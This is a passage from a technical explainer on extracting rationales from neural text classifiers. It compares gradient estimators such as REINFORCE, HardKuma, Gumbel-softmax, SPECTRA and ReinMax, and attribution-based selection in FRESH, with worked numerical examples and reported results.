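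Louizos and colleagues acknowledge that clipping makes these gradients sparse. They expect this to cause little trouble, because rectified linear units, which are standard in neural networks, also have zero slope over half their range. They add that averaging over the noise turns the clipped gate into a smooth function, so training can succeed even when the mean of the unclipped variable is negative or above one. This argument is weaker for a word that the selector has nearly ruled out, because if P(h = 0) is 0.99, the prediction loss can affect that word's a and b in at most one draw out of a hundred.

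The length penalty gives a gradient for every draw, because it depends on the probability of a non-zero value and not on the value drawn. For the example word, this probability rises from 0.843 to 0.848 when a goes from 0.50 to 0.51. The length penalty therefore lowers a whether the draw gave 0, 0.575 or 1. When a word's value is zero, only the penalties give it a direct gradient. The length penalty makes the word even less likely to be selected in later draws, while the contiguity penalty can make it more likely if its neighbours are usually selected.

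### Expected length and expected switches

Lei and colleagues counted the selected words and the switches on each sampled mask. Bastings and colleagues follow Louizos and colleagues in replacing the count with its expected value. Let qᵢ be the probability that word i has a non-zero mask value. From the formula for P(h = 0),

qᵢ = 1 − F(c; aᵢ, bᵢ) = (1 − c^aᵢ)^bᵢ, where c = −l/(r − l)

Each word adds 1 to the length with probability qᵢ and 0 otherwise, so its expected contribution is qᵢ. Summing over the text gives

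E[length] = Σᵢ qᵢ

A switch occurs between words i and i + 1 if one is zero and the other is not. When the program draws the words independently, the probability of each combination is a product, and

E[switches] = Σᵢ [(1 − qᵢ) · qᵢ₊₁ + qᵢ · (1 − qᵢ₊₁)]

For three words with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, the expected length is 1.4 words. The expected number of switches is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, or 1.12 in total. Both sums are smooth functions of a and b, so ordinary backpropagation can minimise them without sampling.

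In the beer experiment, each word's a and b depend on the mask values already drawn, as in the recurrent selector of Lei and colleagues, so the draws are not independent. An exact expectation would have to average over every possible sequence of earlier values. Bastings and colleagues instead compute each qᵢ from the a and b calculated from the mask values already sampled, which reintroduces some noise into the penalty.

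A mask value of 0.05 counts as a whole word in the expected length. Louizos and colleagues point out a similar property for weights, where the penalty depends on whether a weight is non-zero and does not shrink the weights that remain. If the penalty were the sum of the mask values, a selector could give every word in a 145-word review a mask value of 0.05 and be penalised for only about seven words.

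### Steering towards a chosen selection rate

A fixed penalty weight controls length only indirectly, so Lei and colleagues had to tune theirs by hand. *Position* (2025) argues for using constraints instead of fixed penalties throughout deep learning. To illustrate the work that tuning takes, it repeats an earlier bisection search in network pruning, which keeps halving the range of candidate settings.

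Bastings and colleagues specify the selection rate and let training find the weight. Let R be the expected share of non-zero words and ρ the target. The problem is then to minimise the expected loss subject to R = ρ, which they relax into

max over λ, min over φ and θ: E[loss] + λ · (R − ρ)

Here φ and θ are the parameters of the selector and predictor, and λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that changes during training. Gradient descent updates φ and θ to lower this objective, while gradient ascent updates λ to raise it. The slope with respect to λ is R − ρ, so λ grows when the selector keeps too much text and shrinks when it keeps too little. With a target of 13 per cent, a current rate of 30 per cent and a step size of 0.01, one update adds 0.0017 to λ. If the rate later falls to 10 per cent, each update subtracts 0.0003. The formula allows λ to become negative, and the objective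 then rewards longer selections.

The same scheme is now used outside text classification. *LycheeDecode* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses HardKuma to decide which attention heads of a large language model should attend to the whole context and which should reuse a short list of important tokens. A multiplier keeps the expected number of full-context heads near a budget of 32. Because the multiplier cannot fall below zero, it penalises heads over the budget but never rewards adding more.

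In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) limit how much the prediction may change instead of how much text is selected. They explain a model that has already been trained by minimising the number of unmasked words while keeping the new output within a set distance of the original. The user chooses that distance, and the length of the rationale follows from it. This fits the definition of a sufficient rationale more closely than a target rate does, but a target rate makes methods easier to compare because they can select equal amounts of text.

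The multiplier λ adds up past violations. If the selector keeps too much text for a long time, λ can grow so large that it continues to shorten the selection after the target has been met. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022) describes this over-regularisation in network pruning and counters it with "dual restarts", which reset the multiplier.

Bastings and colleagues also tried the multiplier with their reimplementation of the REINFORCE model, which they call Bernoulli after the zero-or-one distribution. Training became unstable and the model sometimes ended up selecting every word, so they returned to fixed weights for it. They don't explain the instability. It seems more likely to come from noise in REINFORCE's estimate of how much each word helps the prediction, since a changing λ has to balance against that estimate. The penalty's formula is probably not the cause,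 because the expected length has a closed form for zero-or-one draws too.

On the beer reviews, HardKuma selected exactly the requested share of words, which was 13 per cent for look and 7 per cent each for smell and palate. Even with the multiplier, Bastings and colleagues still tuned the contiguity weight, choosing from four candidates between 0.0001 and 0.0004.

In *SPECTRA*, Guerreiro and Martins (2021) later trained HardKuma with five random seeds on each of five data sets. Its rationales averaged 8 per cent of a beer review and 3 per cent of an IMDB film review, while methods that needed a fixed length were allowed 10 and 20 per cent. On beer, individual HardKuma runs ranged from 0 to 17 per cent. They report that HardKuma needed careful tuning on each data set and that some seeds produced empty rationales. Including a target selection rate in the objective therefore makes that rate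 easier to reach but does not guarantee it.

### Results on beer, films and inference

For the beer reviews, Bastings and colleagues used the same sentence annotations and recurrent units as Lei and colleagues. They trained for 100 epochs and chose the final models by validation loss.

| Precision (%) | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, reimplemented | 94.8 | 95.1 | 80.5 |
| HardKuma | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |
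| Words selected by both (%) | 13 | 7 | 7 |

HardKuma gains 3.3 points over REINFORCE for look, 1.7 for smell and 9.3 for palate. Look and smell had little room for improvement. REINFORCE did worst on palate, where HardKuma cut the share of words from the wrong sentences roughly in half, from 19.5 to 10.2 per cent. When Bastings and colleagues predicted all the aspects together and varied the selection rate, HardKuma also had lower squared error at small rates, and the two methods' errors converged as they kept more text.

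These precision figures come without any measure of variation between runs. Guerreiro and Martins compared HardKuma's beer rationales with human annotations over five seeds, using an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The score averaged 0.37 and ranged from 0 to 0.90. They found that the rationales were generally good when training did not collapse, so the 98.1 per cent precision for look is best read as what a successful run can achieve.

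The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains sentences in five sentiment classes, from very negative to very positive. With about 40 per cent of the words selected, HardKuma reached a test accuracy of 45.84 per cent and the REINFORCE model 42.22. A classifier that read the full text scored 47.4, with a reported spread of 0.8. Bastings and colleagues' statement that HardKuma matches the full text at this rate is true of their validation results, but on the test set it was 1.6 points lower, about twice the spread. Forty per cent is also a generous selection, since it keeps eight words of a twenty-word sentence.

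SST also labels the sentiment of individual words, so Bastings and colleagues could check which words the selectors dropped when they kept about a quarter of the text. Both selectors dropped mostly neutral words, and HardKuma dropped relatively more of them. This suggests that HardKuma's additional accuracy came from a more sensible choice of words, at least judging by word-level sentiment.

The third experiment uses HardKuma inside an attention mechanism. The task in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) is to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The baseline spreads its attention over every pairing of a word in one sentence with a word in the other. Bastings and colleagues drew each cell of this attention matrix from a HardKuma distribution and set a target of 10 per cent non-zero cells. The model ended at 8.5 per cent, with a test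 accuracy of 85.5 per cent against 86.5 for their reimplemented baseline. It can therefore do without most of the links between words. The selection applies to pairs of words and not to the text itself, so it does not produce a rationale in the sense used for beer reviews.

De Cao and colleagues tested the search alone, with no selector network and no joint training. For one sentence at a time, they looked for the smallest set of words that preserved a fixed sentiment classifier's prediction. Exhaustive search could find the optimal sets for SST sentences of up to 25 words. Re-parameterised Hard Concrete masks found an optimal set for 33 per cent of these sentences, compared with 9 per cent for REINFORCE with a variance-reducing baseline. The F1 scores, which give credit for partial overlap with the optimal set, were closer, at 81 and 74. Passing gradients through the mask clearly helped,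 but the search still missed the optimum for most of these short sentences.

None of this shows that the Kumaraswamy distribution itself matters. Lin and colleagues compared it with Hard Concrete for choosing attention heads. On a set of long-text tasks, the resulting language model averaged 33.07 with Kumaraswamy and 32.13 with Hard Concrete, or 31.11 and 30.25 when they chose the heads with a different training set. Both advantages are modest, at just under one point, and choosing attention heads is quite unlike extracting rationales.

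### Words that are partly in

HardKuma gets its gradients by allowing mask values between zero and one, such as 0.575, and these can remain after training. At test time, Bastings and colleagues replace the random draw with a fixed rule. For each word, they compare the probabilities of an exact zero, an exact one and any value in between. If zero or one is the most probable, the word gets that value. Otherwise, it gets the mean of the Kumaraswamy distribution before stretching. The example word with a = b = 0.5 has probabilities of 0.157, 0.206 and 0.637, so it gets a mask value of about 0.53.

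Bastings and colleagues count every word with a non-zero mask value as part of the rationale when they measure precision and selection rate, so the published rates do not show how many of the selected words were only partly selected. No term in the objective specifically penalises values between 0 and 1, but the length penalty is no lower for a word kept at 0.53 than for one kept at 1.

Multiplying a word's vector by zero removes its content completely, so a word with a mask value of zero is still fully excluded. (In the SST model the predictor still takes a step at each zero vector, so it may register how many words are missing.) It is less clear what it means for a word to be selected, because its mask value can be a fraction. Scaling a vector by 0.53 makes it shorter but leaves its direction unchanged, and a neural network can compensate with larger weights. For this reason, De Cao and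 colleagues treat any non-zero mask value as a leak of information and score each word by its probability of being non-zero. By the same logic, a faithful display of a HardKuma rationale has to include every word with a value above zero, because showing only the words with a value of one would hide text that the predictor had used.

Even a display that shows every selected word can mislead if it highlights them all equally. If "ruby" has a mask value of 1 and "aroma" has 0.1, a reader could not tell that the predictor received them at different strengths. The mask values could also encode the rating. The selector processes the whole review, so in principle it could give a word a value of 0.2 for a poor beer and 0.8 for a good one, and the predictor could learn to infer the rating from that value. The random noise makes this harder during training, but the fixed rule used at test time would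 pass the value on exactly.

Rounding every value to 0 or 1 would restore a clean division, but the predictor would then receive inputs unlike those it had in training. Lin and colleagues do round, making a head a full-context head if its expected value exceeds 0.5. They chose HardKuma because its values already cluster at the two ends, so rounding changes less than it would with an ordinary continuous weight. For text, Guerreiro and Martins call the original test-time rule of Bastings and colleagues critical to good performance with HardKuma, compared with taking the highest-scoring words or the best unbroken span.

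Newer pruning methods control the fractional mask values directly. *LaPrune* (2026) fixes the total budget of a differentiable mask and adds a hardness setting between 0 and 1. As the setting approaches 1, the mask approaches a strict choice of the top k entries, with zeros everywhere else, and the band of scores that receive intermediate values narrows. The mask still has an appreciable slope only within that band.

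## How do the two gradient estimates differ in bias and variance, and what lies between them?

REINFORCE and re-parameterisation both estimate the gradient, which is how the expected cost changes with the selector's parameters. Either estimate can err through bias or variance. Bias is the gap between the estimate's average over many draws and the true gradient. Variance measures how widely single estimates scatter around that average. Averaging over more masks reduces the variance but not the bias. A one-word text can illustrate both kinds of error.

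### One word with two possible costs

Suppose the selector keeps a word with probability p = 0.5, and the cost is c₁ = 1.0 if it keeps the word and c₀ = 1.2 if it drops it. The gradient of the expected cost with respect to the logit is p(1 − p)(c₁ − c₀), or 0.25 × (−0.2) = −0.05. Gradient descent should therefore raise the logit, making the selector more likely to keep the word.

REINFORCE multiplies the cost of each draw by z − p. It returns 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5 when the selector keeps the word and 1.2 × (−0.5) = −0.6 when the selector drops it. The average is −0.05, which is the true gradient, so the estimate has no bias. But each estimate misses by 0.55, eleven times the size of the gradient, and half of them have the wrong sign. Averaging over more draws shrinks the typical error with the square root of their number, so reducing it to 0.05 takes 121 draws.

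Most of this noise comes from the part of the cost that both outcomes share, which has no bearing on whether the word helps. A baseline is a number that the program subtracts from the cost before multiplying. With a baseline of 1.1, the two possible estimates become

(1.0 − 1.1) × 0.5 = −0.05

(1.2 − 1.1) × (−0.5) = −0.05

and the noise is gone. The subtraction adds no bias because z − p averages zero, provided that the baseline does not depend on the draw it corrects.

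This perfect result is specific to this example. If the selection probability were 0.9, the baseline that removes all the noise would be 1.18, but the average cost, the natural choice, would be 1.02. In a longer text, the cost also depends on which other words the selector picks, and no single number can cancel that variation.

### Baselines that cost almost nothing

The survey *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (Niculae, Corro and colleagues, 2023) lists several simple baselines. The program can subtract a running average of recent costs, the cost of the selector's most probable mask, or the cost of another mask drawn independently. A small network can also learn to predict the cost from the text. Niculae and colleagues advise never using REINFORCE without at least one of the simple ones. Lei and colleagues used none, so their beer results come from a version of the method that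 few people would now choose.

The leave-one-out baseline draws several masks for the same text and compares each with the average cost of the others. For two masks z and z′ it gives

½ · (cost(z) − cost(z′)) · (∇ log p(z) − ∇ log p(z′))

In the earlier three-word example, where the two masks cost 0.3 and 0.9, plain REINFORCE made both less likely. The leave-one-out baseline changes the cost of 010 to −0.6 and that of 101 to +0.6, so the update directly raises the probability of 010, the better mask. In the single-word example, two draws give an estimate of 0 when they agree and −0.1 when they differ. The typical error is 0.05, compared with 0.39 for the average of two plain REINFORCE estimates.

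*Coupled Gradient Estimators for Discrete Latent Variables* (Dong, Mnih and Tucker, 2021) tried to improve on leave-one-out REINFORCE. In image models whose hidden variables each take one of several values, leave-one-out REINFORCE outperformed ARS and ARSM, which are more elaborate and need more evaluations of the model. On handwritten digits, however, its training loss of 104.0 was higher than the 103.1 to 103.4 of the paper's three new estimators and the 102.2 of RELAX, an older estimator. With linear models, the new estimators and leave-one-out REINFORCE performed about equally.

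Their estimators build on one for zero-or-one variables, the kind used in masks. It draws two masks designed to differ. For each word, it draws one uniform number u and keeps the word in the first mask if u < p and in the second if 1 − u < p. At p = 0.5 exactly one of the two masks contains the word, so every pair yields a comparison, and the estimate for the single word is −0.05 every time. Dong and colleagues report that this version outperforms leave-one-out. It assumes independent draws for each word, so it would suit the independent selector but not the recurrent one.

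### What a relaxation gets exactly right, and what it misses

A relaxation lets the mask value h lie anywhere between 0 and 1, instead of being one or the other, and then follows the gradient of the loss. The simplest relaxation involves no sampling: it sets h to p and multiplies the word's vector by p. This requires a loss for partly selected words, which the binary problem doesn't define.

If the cost is linear between the two outcomes, it is 1.2 − 0.2h, with slope −0.2 everywhere. Multiplying this by 0.25, the slope of the logistic function, gives −0.05. The relaxation is exact here because, for a linear cost, the cost of the average mask equals the average cost of the masks.

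Now let the cost be 1.2 − 0.2h⁴. It has the same values at 0 and 1, but the word barely lowers the cost until h is close to 1. At h = 0.5 the slope is only −0.1, so the gradient estimate is −0.025, half the true value. If the cost rose around the midpoint, the estimate would even have the wrong sign. More computation would not help, because there is no noise to average away. Neural predictors are not linear in their inputs, so we should expect some bias of this kind.

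The gradient of −0.025 is correct if the finished model will read the word at strength p, because the loss is then 1.2 − 0.2p⁴. HardKuma's gradient is also unbiased for its own objective, the expected loss over masks that may contain fractions. The test-time rule of Bastings and colleagues keeps fractional values, so their model is used roughly as it was trained. Rounding the mask to zeros and ones changes the objective, and the same gradient is biased for the new one. REINFORCE estimates the gradient of the binary objective directly, without computing the loss for a partly selected word.

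### Gumbel-softmax and straight-through selection

The most widely used relaxation in this field is Gumbel-softmax, which *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* had adopted by 2018. *Towards Faithful Explanations* (2024) presents it as a standard way to sample rationale words differentiably. For a word with logit s, the program draws a uniform number u and computes the noise g = log(u / (1 − u)), which has the same distribution as the difference between two draws from the Gumbel distribution. Keeping the word whenever s + g is positive would reproduce the original draw exactly, since this happens with probability p. That rule is still a step, so Gumbel-softmax smooths it:

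h = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s + g)/τ))

Lowering the temperature τ makes the step sharper. With s = 0 and u = 0.7, the mask value is 0.70 at τ = 1, 0.84 at τ = 0.5 and 0.9998 at τ = 0.1.

Lower temperatures reduce the bias and raise the variance. For the straight-line cost, the average gradient is −0.033 at τ = 1, −0.043 at τ = 0.5 and very nearly −0.05 at τ = 0.1. The estimate is biased even for a linear cost because the average of h does not change by exactly as much as p when the logit changes. Single estimates range from 0 to −0.05 at τ = 1 and from 0 to −0.5 at τ = 0.1, where most are close to zero. Niculae and colleagues therefore recommend a temperature well above zero, but not so high that the soft mask stops resembling a hard one.

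A Gumbel-softmax value is always strictly between 0 and 1, so a predictor that uses it receives at least a little of every word. The Hard Concrete distribution of Louizos and colleagues allows exact zeros and ones, but it also produces fractions, and its gradient is still that of a relaxed objective.

Straight-through selection gives the predictor a true binary mask and treats the draw as smooth only in the backward pass. The basic version multiplies the slope of the loss at the drawn value by p(1 − p). The straight-through Gumbel-softmax uses the slope of the smoothed step in place of p(1 − p). For the curved loss, the slope is −0.8 at h = 1 and 0 at h = 0, so the basic version returns −0.2 or 0, and its average is −0.1, twice the true gradient. The predictor never receives fractional words, but the selector's gradient still depends on how the loss would respond to them.

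| Estimate for the single word | Possible values, straight-line cost | Average, straight-line cost | Average, curved cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.5 or −0.6 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| REINFORCE, baseline 1.1 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Mask value set to p | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.025 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | 0 to −0.05 | −0.033 | −0.027 |
| Straight-through | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

The true gradient is −0.05 in both cases. In practice, neither kind of shortcut is clearly better. Niculae and colleagues describe an experiment in which relaxations converged faster and depended less on the starting point, while straight-through methods were better at recovering the hidden structure built into the task. Recovering that structure may matter more for rationales, because people will read the mask.

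### "Lei-style" models trained without REINFORCE

Later papers usually include the model of Lei and colleagues as a baseline, often under the name RNP, for "rationalizing neural predictions", but many train it differently. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020) reports that REINFORCE was unstable, with high variance in the results, and uses Gumbel-softmax for its own model. *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* (2022) re-implements the original framework with straight-through gradients, which it calls simpler, and also replaces the recurrent networks with transformers and fixes the share of selected words. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses Gumbel-softmax and notes that most of its baselines do too. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026)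 follows the original selector-predictor design but samples with straight-through Gumbel-softmax.

A row labelled "RNP" or "Lei et al." is therefore evidence about the design and its joint training, but usually not about REINFORCE. Some comparisons also change two things at once. *Invariant Rationalization* (2020) trains RNP with straight-through gradients but trains a rival, 3PLAYER, with a policy gradient (REINFORCE). 3PLAYER also adds a third network that tries to predict the label from the unselected words. *Rationalization through Concepts* (Antognini and Faltings, 2021) has the same split among its baselines. If 3PLAYER does worse than RNP in such a table, the cause may be the third network or the noisier gradient.

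The choice of estimator can change the results considerably. Guerreiro and Martins trained the Lei design in three ways, with five random seeds each. The models tended to select every word or none, so at test time the researchers kept a fixed number of the highest-scoring words.

| Training method | SST (F1) | AgNews (F1) | IMDB (F1) | Hotels (F1) | Beer (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
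| REINFORCE | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.018 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.019 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.026 |

Gumbel-softmax predicted worse on four of the five data sets and much better on the hotel reviews. But the words it selected agreed more with human annotations: token-level F1 was 0.27 against 0.19 for plain REINFORCE on beer, and 0.36 against 0.16 on hotels. So a paper that swaps the estimator may make the original method look worse than it is on one measure and better than it is on another.

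The moving-average baseline made little difference, which is surprising after the one-word example. It uses a single average for all texts, so it cannot account for some reviews being harder to rate than others. A leave-one-out baseline, which compares masks of the same review, might have helped more, but Guerreiro and Martins did not test one.

### SPECTRA: selection without sampling

Guerreiro and Martins proposed their own method, SPECTRA, to avoid random masks altogether. The selector gives each word a score sᵢ, and an optimisation step inside the network turns the scores into a mask. The step maximises

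Σᵢ sᵢzᵢ + Σᵢ rᵢ zᵢzᵢ₊₁ − ½ Σᵢ zᵢ²

subject to a budget B on the length. The weights rᵢ are zero or positive and reward the selection of neighbouring words, so they do the work of the contiguity penalty. Without the last term, the best mask would consist of zeros and ones and would jump from one selection to another as the scores changed, which is the old problem of the zero slope. The squared term makes the solution vary continuously. (With the pair rewards, the exact form of the relaxed problem is slightly more involved than this formula, because the solver averages over whole masks.)

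Without the pair rewards, the solution is easy to work out by hand. The program subtracts a common threshold from all the scores and clips the results to between 0 and 1, choosing the threshold so that the mask values add up to no more than B. For scores of 1.4, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5 and a budget of 2, the threshold is 0.1 and the mask is 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. If the second score rises by 0.1, the mask becomes 1, 0.85, 0.15 and 0. Backpropagation can differentiate through this shift of 0.05 from the third word to the second.

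With pair rewards, a dynamic program finds the best binary mask by moving through the text and tracking how much of the budget it has used. The number of steps grows with the number of words times the budget, so a 145-word review with a 14-word budget takes about 2,000 steps. The solver runs this search repeatedly to build the continuous solution.

The hard budget replaces a length penalty or a multiplier. *CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, including Guerreiro and Martins, 2023) uses SPECTRA to choose which words of a text to rewrite, and states that it guarantees a maximum number of selected words. In the example, however, three words have non-zero values under a budget of two, because the budget caps the sum of the mask values, which equals the number of selected words only when every value is 0 or 1.

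Guerreiro and Martins describe SPECTRA's gradients as exact, which is true for the relaxed mask. The gradients have no sampling noise, but the predictor still trains on fractional mask values, so the bias with respect to a binary mask remains. A drawback of having no noise is that a word well below the threshold always has a mask value of zero, and its score gets no gradient from the prediction loss, whereas a random selector would occasionally select the word.

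In their experiments, SPECTRA predicted about as well as HardKuma, with an F1 of 0.90 against 0.87 on IMDB and a squared error of 0.017 against 0.019 on beer. Its main advantage was consistency. Over five seeds on IMDB, its F1 ranged from 0.89 to 0.90, while that of REINFORCE ranged from 0.72 to 0.88. Its beer rationales matched human annotations with an average F1 of 0.61 and a minimum of 0.56, though on hotels HardKuma scored higher, at 0.52 against 0.37. Steady training also does not guarantee good rationales with other networks. Liu and colleagues cite an F1 of 0.286 on beer appearance for a version built on the pretrained language model BERT.

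Sparse attention, an older method that doesn't use sampling, predicted just as well but offers no control over the length of the rationale. One variant, fusedmax, selected from 3 to 98 per cent of a beer review depending on the random seed.

### Newer estimators and the missing test on text

REBAR and RELAX combine the two approaches by using a relaxed version of the loss as the baseline for REINFORCE. The soft mask comes from the same noise as the hard one, so the two losses tend to rise and fall together, and subtracting one from the other removes much of the variance. Because this baseline depends on the sampled mask, it would introduce bias, so both methods add its average effect back through a re-parameterised gradient. This keeps the estimate unbiased for the binary objective. Niculae and colleagues point out that the approach needs a fixed rule linking each soft sample to a hard one,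 which exists for binary variables.

Another option is to give most masks a probability of exactly zero and add up the losses of the rest, with no sampling and no fractional words. Niculae and colleagues tested this in a game where one player sends a code word from a vocabulary of 256 and the other must pick the right image out of 16. The best sampling method succeeded 55 per cent of the time. Summing over all 256 words reached 93.37 per cent, and the sparse sum reached 93.35 per cent with about three evaluations per round. For a review, far more masks could remain early in training, when the selector has no clear preference, so a practical version would have to cap their number and accept some bias.

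Recent work has concentrated on improving straight-through gradients. ReinMax, from 2023, averages the slopes at both ends of the line between two choices, whereas the basic straight-through method uses only the slope at the value it drew. For a word with p = 0.9 and a loss of 1.2 − 0.2h², the true gradient is −0.018. The straight-through estimate averages −0.032, and the ReinMax estimate averages −0.018. However, ReinMax is noisier. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through on a small image model.

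ReinMax-Rao and ReinMax-CV are two proposed corrections to ReinMax. ReinMax-Rao averages the noisiest part of the estimate over many noise values that would have led to the same draw. ReinMax-CV uses a similar average to correct the original estimate, which keeps more of ReinMax's low bias. In the model with 64 options per variable, the most of any model tested, the training loss was 114.0 with straight-through gradients, 103.9 with the Gumbel version, 101.1 with ReinMax and 100.2 with ReinMax-Rao. In one smaller configuration, the original ReinMax was still the best.

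Wang and Bui tested their estimators only on images of handwritten digits, and Dong and colleagues also used only images, so neither study trained a rationale model. Wang and Bui suggest that low variance matters more as the number of options per variable grows, but a word in a mask has only two options, so it is unclear how much their estimators would help a rationale model. A more accurate gradient would also not prevent degeneration. Once the predictor relies on uninformative words, masks with those words really do have a low loss, and the selector would only find them faster.

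## How can attribution scores from a trained model supply the rationale?

REINFORCE, HardKuma and the estimators between them all use the predictor's loss to train the selector. Jain and colleagues remove that link. Their method, FRESH, is short for Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding. It fixes every mask before the predictor starts to learn, so no gradient has to pass through the selection. Training has three stages:

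1. Train a support model to predict the label from the full text, like any ordinary classifier.
2. Use the support model to compute an attribution score for every word, and turn the scores into a mask.
3. Cut each text down to its selected words, and train a new predictor on these shortened texts with the original labels.

A new text goes through the same steps at test time. The support model scores the words, a rule selects some of them, and the predictor labels the text from those words alone. Jain and colleagues therefore call the result faithful by construction.

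All three parts use BERT or a closely related model, and Jain and colleagues fine-tuned only the top two layers of each network to save computation. They suspect that a partly frozen network performs poorly with the zero vectors that HardKuma puts in place of unselected words. FRESH avoids this problem because its predictor receives a shorter text with nothing blanked out. FRESH also has no penalty weights to tune.

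### The gradient score

The first of the two scores that Jain and colleagues tried comes from image recognition. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters to the class score. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given input a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied the idea to text. If e stands for the vectors of the input words and S for the score of a class,

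S(e) ≈ w · e + b, where w = ∂S/∂e

One backward pass computes all these derivatives. Backpropagation starts from the class score instead of the loss and continues down to the word vectors, without updating the parameters. A 145-word review takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas deleting each word in turn to see how the output changes would take 146 forward passes.

The result is one derivative for every dimension of every word vector, and the program has to pool them into one score per word. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists three common ways to do this: taking the length of the gradient vector (the L2 norm), adding up its entries, or taking its dot product with the word vector. These methods can rank words differently. Suppose "ruby" has the vector (2, 1) and the gradient (0.3, −0.4), and "pours" has the vector (1, 3) and the gradient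 (0.1, 0.1).

| Pooling rule | "ruby" | "pours" |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Sum of the entries | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Dot product with the word vector | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The first rule ranks "ruby" above "pours", and the other two do the reverse. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work on gradient scores but give no pooling formula, so a reimplementation could select different words. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) explain that the gradient alone measures sensitivity, or how much the output would change if the word's vector changed, while the dot product estimates how much the word contributed to this particular output.

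Both are local approximations and can mislead. Li and colleagues computed gradients for the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". A simple recurrent network correctly classified it as very negative, but nearly all the high scores fell on the second clause, which the network classified as positive on its own. A rationale built from these scores would be "the plot is interesting", and FRESH would train its predictor to associate those words with very negative reviews.

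Gradients can also shrink towards zero, even for important words, when a network fits its data well. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradients at small steps between a blank input and the real one, which takes more computation.

### The attention score

The second score needs no backpropagation. Each layer of BERT computes a new vector for every position in the text from a weighted average over all positions, whose weights are called attention weights. BERT also places a marker called CLS in front of the text, and the classifier predicts the label from this marker's final vector. Jain and colleagues score each word by its attention weight in the average for CLS in the second-to-last layer.

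Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights, so the program averages the weights across heads. BERT splits rarer words into pieces, and the program adds up the weights of a word's pieces. If "carbonation" is split into two pieces with weights of 0.03 and 0.02, its score is 0.05. The program ignores the weights on CLS and other special markers.

Attention weights are available after a forward pass, but they are harder to interpret than gradients. As with the attention model in the beer experiment, a high weight on "ruby" may reflect other words in the review. The weight also describes only one step of the computation, whereas a gradient covers the whole path from the word to the output. Bastings and Filippova recommend using gradients or similar methods instead to find which words mattered most to a prediction.

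Jain and colleagues accept this criticism of attention, which Jain himself had made in earlier work. FRESH can still use attention because the scores only have to pick out words from which a new predictor can learn the task, not explain the support model. On three of the five datasets, attention did this better than gradients.

### From scores to a mask

Jain and colleagues use two rules to turn scores into masks. The top-k rule keeps the k highest-scoring words, wherever they appear. The contiguous rule keeps the span of k consecutive words with the highest total score.

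| Word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| Top-k mask | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contiguous mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top-k rule selects words 2, 4 and 6, which total 0.90. The four possible spans total 0.37, 0.60, 0.33 and 0.63, so the contiguous rule selects words 4 to 6. This span omits the word with the second-highest score and includes one that scores only 0.03, but it is easier to read.

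Both rules find the best mask for the given scores almost instantly. A mask's total is the sum of its words' scores, so sorting the words by score solves the top-k problem exactly, as it does when finding the smallest sufficient subset of a linear model. For a contiguous rationale of 29 words in a 145-word review, the program compares only 117 sums and never runs the predictor. Finding the mask from which the predictor can best tell the label is still hard, because that mask need not be the one with the highest total.

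Someone also has to choose k. Jain and colleagues set it to 20 per cent of the text for SST and for AgNews, a set of news articles sorted by topic. For the other three datasets they used the average length of human annotations, rounded to the nearest ten per cent. This gave 10 per cent for Evidence Inference (abstracts of clinical trials), 20 per cent for MultiRC (questions about a passage) and 30 per cent for a set of film reviews. The resulting rationales range from about three words in an SST sentence to more than 200 in a film review. The 30 per cent for film reviews is close to the share of words annotated in the test set, 31 per cent, but the annotations cover only 9 per cent of the words in the training set and 7 per cent in the development set. Choosing k from the training data would therefore have given much shorter rationales for the film reviews.

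### Training a tagger on the masks

The program can train a tagger to predict the masks instead of applying the rule directly. The tagger performs the same task as Lei and colleagues' selector, but each word now has a target of 0 or 1, so ordinary supervised training is enough. Jain and colleagues call these targets pseudo-labels because they come from the support model rather than from people.

The tagger labels each word separately, so it has the same difficulty with phrases as the independent selector. Jain and colleagues suggested adding a conditional random field, a layer that scores neighbouring labels together, but did not test one.

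Training the tagger on pseudo-labels alone did not improve the results. This is unsurprising, because the tagger only learns to imitate the rule. The advantage of using a tagger is that human annotators can supply some of its targets. Jain and colleagues tried this with annotations for 0, 20, 50 and 100 per cent of the training data. The annotations helped a little on Evidence Inference and not at all on MultiRC. With an added penalty for disagreeing with the annotators, the model of Lei and colleagues improved considerably on Evidence Inference, though its results still varied a lot between runs. It too gained nothing on MultiRC. FRESH may have had less to gain because its tagger already had a rough guide to where to look from the support model's scores.

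### One budget per document or one for the dataset

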